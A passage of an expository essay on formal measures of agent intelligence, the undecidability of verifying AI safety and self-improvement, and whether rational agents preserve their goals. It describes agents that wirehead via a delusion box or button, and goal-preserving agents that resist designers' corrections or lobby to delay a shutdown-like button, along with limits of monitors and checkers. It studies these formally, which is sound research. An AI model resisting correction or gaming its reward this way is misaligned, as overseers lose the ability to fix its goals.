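Alexander proves that, under the voting method, a team of this kind is always exactly as good as one of its two members. If the colours are swapped, so that B plays White and A plays Black, the team scores 1.0 with both. But if the games as White form a winning set, the team is no better than B, although B plays much worse as Black, because games as Black then never affect the comparison. Alexander concedes that his comparisons are a rather monolithic approximation to real intelligence.

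Another theorem is about agents that stop trying once they have earned enough. It assumes that skipping a turn earns nothing and that no single reward exceeds 1. Suppose A is better than B, and B would be just as good if it quit after reaching a total of 5. Then B earns less than 6 on a winning set of environments, so A can quit after reaching 6 and still be better than B.

If rewards are never negative, quitting early cannot make an agent better. When rewards can be negative, quitting may protect what the agent has already earned but forfeit larger gains elsewhere. Alexander concludes that which agent is better should then depend on how much risk one is willing to take.

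This comparison requires choosing a free ultrafilter. Mathematicians can prove that free ultrafilters exist, but also, in a precise sense, that nobody can exhibit one, so nobody can carry out the comparison in general. The ultrafilters that people can write down have a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison, and using one of them brings back the problem of the agent that ignores everything it observes.

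Different free ultrafilters also give different rankings. If A earns more than B in infinitely many environments on the list and less in infinitely many others, some free ultrafilter ranks A higher and another ranks B higher. A ranks higher under every free ultrafilter only when it earns more in all but finitely many environments. On a list of all computable environments, this never happens for two policies that behave differently, because each has infinitely many buddy environments.

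Alexander regards the ultrafilter as a single parameter that stands for many separate choices, such as how to treat risk and the distant future. This keeps the theory simple, but someone who wants to know which of two agents is better still has to make those choices. He also criticises the Legg-Hutter score for depending almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex. The figure of 100 depends on the machine, since some machines have no programs that short.

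### Does reward measure success?

All these methods count an agent as successful when it earns reward. Legg and Hutter chose reward because a general test needs a way to convey the goal to any agent, including the many that do not understand language, much as a trainer uses treats to show a dog what to do.

The post *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects that maximising reward is a fixed goal, so the score does not measure how effectively an agent pursues any other goal. In an extreme case from Leike and Hutter, an agent that minimises reward has the lowest possible score, but scoring that low is as hard as scoring very high, because reversing the rewards turns one task into the other. Alexander and Hutter consider using the absolute value of their symmetric score, which would give an agent and its dual the same rank. That would help with an agent that seeks punishment,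 but not with one that ignores rewards and skilfully collects keys.

One suggestion in the discussion of the post is to measure how well an agent achieves convergent instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, which help with almost any final goal. This would detect competence in many agents whose final goals are unknown. But it would underrate an agent whose final goal requires few resources, and someone would have to decide which instrumental goals to include.

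A more direct approach is to infer each agent's goal from its behaviour and then measure how well the agent achieves it. But any policy is perfect for some contrived goal, so the observer first has to exclude such goals. Even then, utilities have no common unit. If one agent scores 0.9 on its own goal and another scores 0.7 on a different goal, doubling the second utility function reverses their order without changing either agent. Measuring each agent on a scale from random play to the best possible play removes the units, but then a thermostat can tie with a chess champion. Kosoy's measure avoids this tie because it depends on how complex a policy must be to do as well as the agent does.

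Other researchers measure agents without using goals or rewards. Gamez argues that relying on goals and rewards creates serious problems for universal measures of intelligence, and proposes an algorithm based on how accurately a system predicts. Alexander's *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* ranks idealised agents by what they know about ordinals, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. An agent's level is the smallest ordinal that is at least as large as every computable ordinal for which the agent knows a valid code. These measures do not show whether an agent can use what it knows to achieve anything.

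### Does the cost of computing matter?

Two agents with the same policy get the same score even if one needs a second for each move and the other a thousand years. Legg and Hutter argue that if limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, a definition of intelligence need not mention it. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, they say, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that nobody would call a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. Their score does reward agents that learn from little data.

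The argument about the rat is convincing within its scope, but ignoring computation has stranger results. Leike and Hutter show that a computable policy can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by storing AIXI's first moves in a table. With $\gamma = 0.9$, storing the first 44 moves is enough to get within a hundredth of AIXI's score. If each step can bring only two combinations of observation and reward, the table needs about 18 trillion entries. By this measure, the table would be almost as intelligent as any agent can be. It exists as a mathematical object, though no general procedure could fill it in.

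An observer can include speed in the comparison by counting "not ready yet" as an action. An agent's delays are then part of its policy, and they reduce its reward wherever the environment does not wait. The size of the table matters only if the observer also counts memory.

### Does there have to be a ranking?

The Legg-Hutter score and Alexander's method both assume that any two agents are comparable. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) rejects this assumption. It defines general intelligence in almost the same words as Legg and Hutter, as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, but argues that this ability can't be reduced to a single quantity without arbitrary choices. It also predicts that AI systems will combine superhuman performance in some areas with surprising errors in others. The results on machines and ultrafilters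 support the claim about arbitrary choices, at least for the class of all computable environments, where every complete ranking depends on a choice that the theory does not settle.

Alexander accepts that not all instances of intelligence are comparable in the ordinary sense, and takes this as a reason to have many rankings instead of one. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, offer another alternative. They divide general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties and assess AI systems in relation to human abilities. A system that is better than another in all ten dominates it over those faculties, whatever their relative importance. If the faculties varied independently, the chance that either of two equally matched systems was ahead in all ten would be only 1 in 512. In practice abilities tend to go together, so dominance should be more common.

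An agent deciding whether to modify itself can compare its present policy with a proposed successor without ranking all agents. It has one utility function and one set of beliefs about its environment, so it only needs to know which of the two policies has the higher value. But no general procedure can determine this for every pair of programs, even in a simple environment.

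## Whether an agent can ever violate a condition

A value is an average, so an agent can have a very high value and still do something disastrous once in a million steps. Whether a violation is possible depends on individual histories. A policy can violate a condition in a class of environments if, in at least one of them, some history that breaks the condition has nonzero probability. Otherwise it *never* violates the condition in that class. A mouse that always follows the smell of cheese never moves away from the cheese in boxes where the smell is reliable, but it can if the class includes a box where the smell is misleading.

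People often have evidence only for weaker claims. One is that the agent violates the condition with probability at most $p$, which means little without a time span. A mouse with a one-in-a-billion chance of erring on each move has a 63% chance of erring at least once in a billion moves. The claim that the agent has not violated the condition so far is weaker still, since a mouse with a 0.3% chance of erring on each move has a 5% chance of making 1,000 moves without a mistake.

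In a known environment, saying that an agent never violates a safety condition is equivalent to saying that it violates the condition with probability 0, because every violation occurs in some finite history that has a positive probability. The two claims can differ for other conditions. If a mouse tosses a coin every day to decide whether to fetch its cheese, it eventually fetches the cheese with probability 1, but no finite number of tosses guarantees that it will.

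### A battery and a stored goal

The usual way to prove that an agent never violates a safety condition is to find an *invariant*, a statement about the current state that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. By induction, the statement is then always true. If the condition concerns several steps, such as "never recharge twice in a row", the state must include a record of the last action.

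Suppose a robot has a battery with level 0, 1 or 2 and a stored goal that is either intact or overwritten. It starts at level 2 with its goal intact. Its policy is to work at level 2 and recharge at levels 0 and 1. Working uses one unit of charge, and recharging adds one. At level 0 the memory loses power, and a fault may overwrite the goal. The condition is that the stored goal stays intact.

| State | Action | Possible next states |
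|---|---|---|
| 2, intact | work | 1, intact |
| 1, intact | recharge | 2, intact |
| 0, intact | recharge | 1, intact, or 1, overwritten |
| 2, overwritten | work | 1, overwritten |
| 1, overwritten | recharge | 2, overwritten |
| 0, overwritten | recharge | 1, overwritten |

Searching the reachable states is one way to settle the question. The search begins with the starting state, adds every state that can follow it, and does the same for each new state until there are no more to add. Here it goes from (2, intact) to (1, intact) and stops, because the only state that follows is (2, intact) again. The robot can reach only two of the six states, and its goal is intact in both.

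The other way is induction, which needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. "The goal is intact and the level is at least 1" is an invariant. It is true at the start. If it is true at level 2, the robot works and drops to level 1, where no fault can overwrite the goal. If it is true at level 1, the robot recharges to level 2. The weaker statement "the goal is intact" is not an invariant, because it is true in the state (0, intact) but may be false one step later. Finding a suitable stronger statement is often the hard part of such a proof.

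Induction can also cover infinitely many cases at once. If the battery's capacity can be any number of units from two upwards, and the robot works whenever it has at least two units, the same argument applies to every size of battery. A search would have to check each size separately.

Now suppose that work sometimes uses two units. The robot can then go from level 2 straight to level 0, where a fault may overwrite its goal, so a violation takes only two steps. This drop breaks the induction at the step where the robot works. The policy is unchanged and the earlier proof was correct, but the proof assumed that work always uses one unit, so it doesn't apply to this robot.

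The violation may take a long time to appear. If one job in a hundred uses two units, and a fault overwrites the goal on half of the robot's visits to level 0, each job has a 0.5% chance of leading to a violation. The robot has a 61% chance of completing 100 jobs with its goal intact but less than a 1% chance of completing 1,000. The proof would hold again if the battery had three units, the robot worked only when the battery was full, and no job ever used all three units.

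### An agent that violates the condition exactly if a program halts

In principle, a search can settle the question for any finite system. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers deterministic programs that use at most $m$ bits of memory. Such a program has at most $2^m$ configurations, so if it runs for $2^m$ steps without a violation, it has repeated a configuration and will loop forever without one. The search takes about a million steps for 20 bits, but for a million bits, which is a small memory, the number of steps has about 300,000 digits.

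If an agent has no fixed limit on its memory and running time, the search may never end, and no other method can answer the question for all such agents. The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program $T$ ever stops when it runs on a given input $I$. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm answers this correctly in every case. Suppose that an algorithm $D$ did. One could then write a program $G$ that reads the code of any program, uses $D$ to determine whether that program stops when given its own code, and then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if it is no. When $G$ is given its own code, $D$'s answer about $G$ is wrong either way.

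To apply this to agents, take the robot for which work always uses one unit, and give it a computer with unlimited memory. Between jobs, the robot carries out one more step of $T$ on the input $I$. If $T$ ever stops, the robot overwrites its own goal. In all other respects it behaves as before. Then

$$\text{the robot violates the condition} \iff T \text{ halts on } I.$$

Anyone can build such a robot for any $T$ and $I$, so a method that determined for every agent whether it can violate the condition would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, no such method exists, and the question is *undecidable*.

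This robot takes every step on time, so requiring agents to act promptly does not make the question decidable. The difficulty comes from the unlimited length of the whole run.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses a construction of this kind to argue that nobody can compute whether an arbitrary program will harm humans. The proof goes back to a 2016 preprint of the same title. In the proof, a program runs $T$ on $I$ and then harms humans, so it harms them if and only if $T$ halts. The proof does not depend on how intelligent the program is or on what counts as harm, as long as some program can cause it.

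Pérez-Acle gives an example based on an open problem. A program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. According to Goldbach's conjecture, there is no such number. Mathematicians have found none below $4 \times 10^{18}$, but nobody has proved the conjecture. The program can open the safe if and only if the conjecture is false, so it will pass every test that anyone can run in practice, and nobody knows whether it can ever open the safe.

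When a question about agents is undecidable, no single method can give the correct answer for all of them. The question can still have a definite answer for each agent, and that answer is sometimes easy to find. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would settle the case of this program.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that almost every question about what programs do is undecidable. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on the function that a program computes, and *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others do not. *Rice's theorem* is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property.

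The proof again uses the halting construction. Let $P$ be a property, and suppose that a program that runs forever without output lacks it. (If it has $P$, the same proof works with the opposite property.) Let $q$ be some program that has $P$. For any $T$ and $I$, we can build a program that first runs $T$ on $I$ and then behaves exactly like $q$. If $T$ halts, the new program computes the same function as $q$, so it has $P$. If $T$ runs forever, the new program never produces output, so it lacks $P$. Deciding $P$ would therefore solve the halting problem.

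The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, because they are not semantic. For example, it is easy to check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines or contains the instruction "overwrite the goal".

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows how to treat an agent that interacts with an environment as a function. The inputs are a description of the task and the results of any random events, and the output is the resulting history. Rice's theorem therefore applies to agents, and it covers other semantic properties as well as safety conditions. One such property is "this policy is optimal for the utility function $u$", so even with a precise behavioural definition of having a goal, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given goal.

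Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI systems. They assume that people have already expressed what they want as a computable *judge*, a function that accepts or rejects each output given its input. The judge has to reject at least one output and accept at least one for every input. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary AI system, whether the judge would accept all of its outputs. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that they are rephrasing established theorems. Writing a judge may be the hardest part of the problem, but assuming that one exists makes the negative result stronger, because the question remains undecidable even if everyone agrees on what the system should do.

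### What running an agent can confirm

No method can decide for every agent whether it can violate a safety condition, but if a violation is possible, a search can find it. Any violation of a safety condition appears after finitely many steps, so running the agent long enough will reveal it. If the agent or its environment is random, the search can instead go through all possible histories in order of length. If no violation is possible, the search may go on forever, and the lack of a violation so far never proves that none will come.

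No general procedure can eventually confirm all the agents that never violate the condition and only those. If one existed, an observer could alternate between running it and searching for violations. One of the two would eventually give an answer, so the observer could always decide whether an agent ever violates the condition, but that question is undecidable.

Pérez-Acle works out this asymmetry for a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and has to decide whether to let it run. The gatekeeper has a list of rules for approving programs and another for rejecting them, and each decision requires evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The programs are deterministic and can use unlimited time and memory. The results for three conditions are:

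| Condition | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm all compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never opens the safe | yes | no |
| Its published report is the same whichever of two secrets it receives | no | no |
| It eventually answers every request | no | no |

Only the condition about the safe is a safety condition in the sense used here. If one of the two reports breaks off earlier than the other, the program may have leaked the secret or may only be slow, and we can't tell which by waiting for any finite time. A missing answer to a request may also still arrive, and a program that has answered a million requests may not answer the next one.

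According to a more general theorem in the same paper, evidence can confirm a statement about a program's visible behaviour exactly when some finite record is enough to establish it and a machine can list all such records. "The robot checks its battery before its first job" is such a statement, because nothing the robot does later can make it false. Pérez-Acle recommends writing requirements in this form where possible. That seems sensible, but such a requirement may be a poor substitute for the original one, since a robot that checks its battery before its first job may still lose its goal during its tenth.

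The lists also leave gaps that the gatekeeper cannot fill by adding rules. Suppose an approval list covers only safe programs, and the procedure for checking its evidence takes $n$ bits to write down. Then the list misses infinitely many safe programs, including at least one of about $n$ bits.

These are worst-case results, and Pérez-Acle also measured how often the difficulty arises in ordinary cases. Among 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, only 1.6% were unsafe, excluding a few that could not be classified. A test that stopped after 8 steps missed none of the unsafe programs of length 4 but 30% of those of length 24. A test of 128 steps missed none at any length. So a short test is usually right about random programs, though the number of steps it needs grows with their length. This is weak evidence about programs that people or AI systems write for a purpose, and Pérez-Acle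 does not claim that the percentages apply to them.

### Whether a condition survives self-modification

An agent that satisfies a condition today may stop satisfying it after changing its own code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, represents such changes by a computable rule $\Phi$, which turns the code $x$ of a program into the code $\Phi(x)$ of its next version. The theorem is that, under certain assumptions, no algorithm decides for every $x$ whether

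$$x \text{ has property } P \iff \Phi(x) \text{ has property } P.$$

The assumptions are:

- $P$ is a non-trivial semantic property.
- A program that never produces any output lacks $P$, and its next version lacks $P$ too.
- At least one program has $P$ and loses it in the change.
- If two programs compute the same function, their next versions also compute the same function.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the change preserves the status of $P$" rather than to $P$ itself. By the last assumption, this property depends only on the function that the program computes, so it is semantic. It is non-trivial because it is true of the silent program and false of the program that loses $P$.

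The theorem covers less than its description suggests. It assumes that the silent program, which does nothing, lacks $P$, but that program satisfies every condition of the form "never do X". As stated, the theorem therefore does not apply to safety conditions such as keeping the stored goal intact.

Gumbau Mezquita also concludes that no algorithm can determine whether a program will keep $P$ even if we already know that it has $P$ now. The paper's own example shows that this does not follow. In that example, $P$ is the property of giving an output for every input, and the change deletes the outputs for all inputs except 0. No program has $P$ after this change, so if we know that a program has $P$ now, we know that it will lose it. The only undecidable question here is whether the program has $P$ to begin with.

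The stronger conclusion nevertheless holds for some rules for self-modification, including for safety conditions. Consider robots that only recharge until their first update, which installs the robot that runs $T$ between jobs. Every such robot keeps its goal intact before the update, and afterwards it can overwrite its goal if and only if $T$ halts. An algorithm that predicted, for all such robots, whether the robot can ever overwrite its goal would therefore solve the halting problem, even if it were told that the condition holds now.

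A system can have a lasting guarantee even if its behaviour never stops changing. Suppose that the battery robot learns a new kind of job at every update, and that its design ensures that every job uses at most one unit. The induction still works. Gumbau Mezquita therefore goes too far in inferring that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee, and hence that no general intelligence can have one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem need not apply if a system may choose only from a fixed set of permitted changes. The theorem therefore counts against guarantees only for agents that may change themselves in any way.

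### Whether a successor is an improvement

Whether a proposed successor is better than the present agent is also undecidable in general. Jiří Wiedermann claimed this in 2012, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove it in *The Self-Improvement Problem* for a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. An automatic *gate* receives the present program and a proposed successor, and must always either approve or reject the change. No gate can approve all improvements and nothing else.

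The halting construction gives a short proof. Let the present program output 0, so that its score is 0. For any $T$ and $I$, let the successor run $T$ on $I$ and then output 1. The successor is an improvement exactly when $T$ halts, so a gate that was always right would solve the halting problem. Moser and colleagues instead prove the result with programs that refer to their own code, and have checked their main theorems with the proof assistant Lean. They note that the result is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. The result extends to any score that depends only on the function a program computes, as long as at least one program scores higher than another.

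The second theorem goes further beyond Rice's theorem than the first. It shows that no gate can always find an improvement when the list of proposals contains one, even if the gate does not have to judge every proposal and can read the program that generates the list. This remains true if the gate can make random choices and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Both theorems assume that the gate is a computer program, so they do not cover a gate that consults a person.

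A gate can avoid approving any bad change by rejecting everything, or avoid missing any good change by approving everything, but no gate can meet both demands. A more useful compromise is to approve a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. Such a gate makes no false approvals as long as its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. An agent that applies such a gate to its own successors also has to trust their proofs, which Löb's theorem makes difficult.

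Time limits make the question decidable. If a program counts as successful only when it gives the right output within a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many proposals, the gate can simply run them all. But it then measures success within the limit, which may be different from success. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes that makes the difference plain. With four tasks, it goes as follows:

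| Version | Tasks solved within the limit | Tasks solved slowly | Tasks solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| After one change | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| After two changes | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The gate applies its own score correctly in approving both changes, but the program can then solve only half as many tasks. None of these programs refers to the gate or tries to deceive it. Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss in this example.

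### Agents designed for proof

The halting construction shows that any general method fails on some agents, but not that it fails on all of them. An engineer can choose which agents to build. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing advanced AI, points out that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "only for arbitrary programs." *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, similarly explains that the argument does not rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

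*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their earlier paper, describes how to build such agents. The designer starts with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combines them only by operations that provably preserve it. This produces an infinite collection of systems that all provably have the property. The battery robot that learns new jobs is a simple case, because any sequence of jobs that each use one unit, with recharging in between, preserves the invariant.

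Ordinary neural networks perform a fixed number of operations for each input, so they always finish. If the input has $L$ bits, there are $2^L$ possible inputs, and the judge could in principle check the output for each. This is feasible for 20 bits, which give about a million inputs, but not for a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, which gives about $10^{236}$. A design that needs less computation has the judge check each output while the system is in use and replaces any rejected output with an acceptable default, so the system produces only outputs that the judge accepts.

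This filter slows the model somewhat and loses some useful outputs, and its guarantee is only as reliable as the judge. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time. Melo and colleagues warn that putting a network in a loop, as people do to turn a language model into an agent, can remove the guarantee, because nothing ensures that the loop ends or that the judge has evaluated the whole sequence of actions.

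They therefore propose that AI systems should always stop after a limited number of steps. A counter that ends the run achieves this directly. They also suggest a utility function with a penalty that grows until it outweighs any possible reward. This is less secure because the agent stops only if it really maximises that function, and the design was supposed to avoid relying on that kind of claim. In either case, the agent cannot do anything that takes longer than the limit.

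Checking can still take a lot of computation when a program's running time or memory is limited. Pérez-Acle proves that if programs may run for at most $T$ steps, any checker that is always right must take roughly $T$ steps on some of them, so in the worst case it is not much faster than running the program in a sealed test environment. A checker that is always right about programs with $m$ bits of memory needs at least about $m$ bits of memory.

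For this reason, most practical designs do not try to be right about every program. Pérez-Acle points out that a gatekeeper only needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and no forbidden ones. Whether it admits the remaining safe programs does not matter for the guarantee. Several existing systems work in this way or change the problem in some other way:

| Design | What it guarantees | What it gives up |
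|---|---|---|
| The Linux kernel's checker for extension programs admits only those it can prove safe | No admitted program is unsafe | Some safe programs |
| Ethereum, a blockchain, charges for each step of computation and sets a limit | Every computation ends | Computations that need more steps |
| Proof-carrying code has to arrive with a proof of safety | No admitted program is unsafe | Safe programs for which nobody can supply a proof |
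| A monitor blocks the forbidden operation during the run | The operation never happens | The original behaviour of the program, and some speed |
| A self-modifying agent may make only changes from a proven list | The invariant survives every change | All improvements that are not on the list |

A safe rule can reject many safe machines. Pérez-Acle classified every small machine of a simple type and then applied the crudest safe rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden operation appears nowhere in it. The rule admitted 72% of the safe machines with three states but only 47% of those with five. A better rule would admit more, since machines this small can be classified exactly.

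Gumbau Mezquita objects that finite designs only move the difficulty elsewhere. A search can check an agent in one finite world, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can decide, for every condition, whether it holds in all finite worlds. This is correct, and it matters for an agent whose surroundings nobody can list in advance. But again, the theorem only rules out a single algorithm that works for every condition. Some individual conditions can still be settled, as the induction for the battery robot does for batteries of every size.

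A more serious limitation is that every proof depends on its model. The designers of a provable agent have to know how much charge each job can use and list every way a fault can reach the memory. Pérez-Acle notes that a forbidden operation is a specified event, not a model of harm, so a robot can avoid it forever and still do damage in some other way. The proof about the battery robot also assumes a fixed policy. The designer decided that the robot would recharge in time and never overwrite its own goal, but an agent that chooses actions by expected utility might decide otherwise.

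## Whether a rational agent would change its own goals

An agent that chooses its actions by expected utility might overwrite its own goal if it has the means. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems would instead protect their utility functions from modification.

Suppose a mouse wants cheese and comes across a pill that would make it want grain instead. The mouse expects to eat cheese on nine days out of ten if it leaves the pill alone, but on only one day in ten if it takes the pill, because it would then spend its time looking for grain. It judges both options by its present goal, which counts only cheese, so it refuses the pill even though grain would satisfy it afterwards.

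The argument needs four premises:

- The agent judges possible futures by its present utility function.
- It correctly predicts how a change of goal would alter its later behaviour.
- A future self with a different goal would do less well by the present one.
- Nothing else that follows from the change makes up for this loss.

Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because he expects them in advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. He also allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions. A system can be an exception if any of the four premises is false for it.

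### Three ways to value a self-modification

In the model of Everitt and colleagues, each action also selects the agent's next policy or its next utility function. If the utility function changes, the agent then follows the best policy for the new one. Everitt and colleagues deliberately exaggerate the agent's powers by letting it make essentially any modification at any time. The agent still can't select every policy. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and each action names a policy, so there are always more policies than names. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy can still have a name.

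What such an agent does depends on how it calculates value. Suppose that at step $k$, after history $h$, it takes an action $a_k$ that installs the utility function $u_{k+1}$ and the policy $\pi_{k+1}$. It then observes $e_k$, and the history becomes $h' = ha_ke_k$. Everitt and colleagues compare three value functions:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_{k+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\mathrm{he},\pi}(h')\right]\\
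\text{ignorant:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1(h') + \gamma V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h')\right]\\
\text{realistic:}\quad & Q^{\mathrm{re}}(ha_k) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_1(h') + \gamma V^{\mathrm{re},\pi_{k+1}}(h')\right]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $Q(ha)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, and $V^\pi(h)$ is the value of taking the action $\pi$ selects. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. This contradicts Omohundro's first premise. An *ignorant* agent uses its original utility function throughout but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions, however it modifies itself. This assumption contradicts the second premise. A *realistic* agent uses its original utility function and predicts its behaviour from the policy it will actually have.

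### A button that makes everything perfect

Suppose an agent earns a utility of 1/2 for each step it works. It can instead press a button that replaces its utility function with one that assigns 1 to every history. Pressing takes a whole step, in which the agent does no work, and the discount factor is 0.9. Working forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$.

For the hedonistic agent, every step after the press counts as 1, so pressing is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ if the old function still applies to the step in which it presses. In the formula above, the new function already applies to that step, which raises the value to 10, but the agent presses either way.

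The realistic agent expects that its successor, which is satisfied with everything, will have no reason to work. If the successor does nothing, the original function assigns 0 to every later step, so pressing is worth 0. Even if the successor kept working, pressing would be worth only $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$.

The ignorant agent always values pressing the button at 4.5, because it assumes that it will keep working afterward. It leaves the button alone only because pressing wastes a step. If it could press the button while working, both options would be worth 5, and it might choose either.

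| Agent | Keep working | Press | Press while working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 9 or 10 | 9.5 or 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Realistic, if the successor stops working | 5 | 0 | 0.5 |

### The theorems and their proofs

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent acts optimally if it installs the constant function 1 at every step, whatever else it does. No utility is above 1, so no policy can be worth more than $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \ldots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, and this policy reaches that maximum. The result stays the same if the agent correctly predicts how its behaviour will change, because it would judge that behaviour by the new function too. Everitt and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect scores and might be hard to stop. It might instead be indifferent to shutdown.

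The theorem about ignorant agents is that two policies have the same value if they differ only in one self-modification:

$$V^{\mathrm{ig},\tilde\pi}(h) = V^{\mathrm{ig},\pi}(h).$$

An ignorant agent predicts the same actions, and therefore the same observations and utilities, whichever modification it makes. Even an optimal ignorant agent may then install the worst possible policy. It does not seek to harm itself, but it has no reason to avoid an action that happens to damage its computer.

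For a realistic agent, suppose that the first policy $\pi_1$ is optimal. Then every later policy $\pi_t$ that the agent installs also acts optimally by the original utility function:

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_t(h)) = Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}(h\,\pi_1(h)) \quad\text{for every history } h \text{ that the agent reaches.}$$

The proof is by induction. Suppose the agent were about to install a successor that would make a mistake after some observation. The agent assigns every observation a positive probability, so the possible mistake lowers the value of installing that successor. The agent would do better to take the same action on the world and install $\pi_1$, so an optimal agent does not install the faulty successor. The successor it does install is optimal at the next step, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own choice.

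This guarantees goal preservation in the behavioural sense. The agent may still rewrite itself, for example to compute faster, as long as it does equally well by $u_1$. Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since they define the realistic value function as the performance they want. The theorem also shows that no chain of modifications can undo this performance, where each modified agent makes the next modification.

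The guarantee covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to. If the agent never enters a certain room, it may install a successor that would behave terribly there. If a motor fault then carried the successor into the room, the guarantee would not apply. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification would do and can find the best action, although whether a successor is an improvement is undecidable in general.

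### Why ties matter

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a result of this kind in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He started from a different concern, that an agent can leave its utility function unchanged and falsify its observations instead. Ring and Orseau had described a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent replace its observations, and had argued that an agent seeking observed rewards would use it to see the highest reward at every step.

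Hibbard proposed defining utility in terms of the agent's model of the world, which it has to learn. In one of his examples, the agent can observe a switch and earns 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. The switch can change only once every four steps, so an agent that watches it is certain of three of every four predictions and guesses the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If the agent used the delusion box to block its view, it would have to guess every time and would average 0.5, so it prefers to see the switch.

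Hibbard proves that such an agent would never rewrite its utility function in a way that made delusion attractive. If another policy were strictly better after some history, it would also have to be strictly better after at least one of the observations that could follow. This contradicts the definition of the agent's own policy as the best available after every history.

Hibbard assumes that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement, since it would otherwise have no reason to go to the effort. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-rewriting program, has the same requirement. With this tie-breaking rule, an ignorant agent would never modify itself on purpose either, even though it doesn't understand what a modification would do, because it never sees any benefit in one. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's guarantee therefore fails to separate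 ignorant agents from realistic ones. When they let the agent break ties in any way, only the realistic agent remains safe. The two-handed agent at the button, for example, is safe only with Hibbard's rule.

Hibbard also explains that an agent that never changes its policy can still improve its picture of the world, because learning is already part of the policy. The agent learns from its history, but it evaluates a change of utility function by using its current function to judge the future outcomes it expects.

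### What a goal-preserving agent resists

If the designers made a mistake in $u_1$, a realistic agent preserves the mistake. Suppose they discover that the work in the button example is harmful and try to give the agent a utility function for another job. The agent would lose 5 units of utility as measured by its present function, so it would give up any amount below 5 to stop them. Everitt and colleagues list this as one of three problems with realistic agents.

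If designers let the utility function itself change as the agent learns what people want, each update changes the agent's goal, so the agent would rather turn itself into one that no longer learns. A fixed utility function that refers to people's wishes as an unknown fact about the world would avoid this conflict. Exploration would remain a problem, because an agent designed to sometimes try random actions expects to lose utility by them and may install a successor that doesn't explore. The agent can then remain stuck with a wrong model of the world.

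In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2020) tries to make agents *corrigible*, meaning that they do not resist attempts by authorised people to change their goals. In his simulations, an agent runs a car factory that can build ten cars per step. Each petrol car is worth 2 and each electric car is worth 1, but people will eventually press a button that changes the value of a petrol car to $-2$. The agent can delay them by lobbying, which reduces the number of cars it can build by one per step. The agent searches all possible futures with perfect knowledge, so its choices are not the result of poor planning.

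Without any correction, the agent lobbies. Holtman adds a one-off bonus at the moment when people press the button:

$$\text{bonus} = V(\text{had nobody pressed it}) - V(\text{now that somebody has}).$$

If the factory ran forever with a discount factor of 0.9, building petrol cars would be worth 200 and building electric cars 100, so the bonus would be 100. The agent then does equally well no matter when someone presses the button, so it has no reason to build fewer cars in order to lobby. In the simulations, it stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power that Holtman reports for the corrected agent.

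### When the world pays for a change of goal
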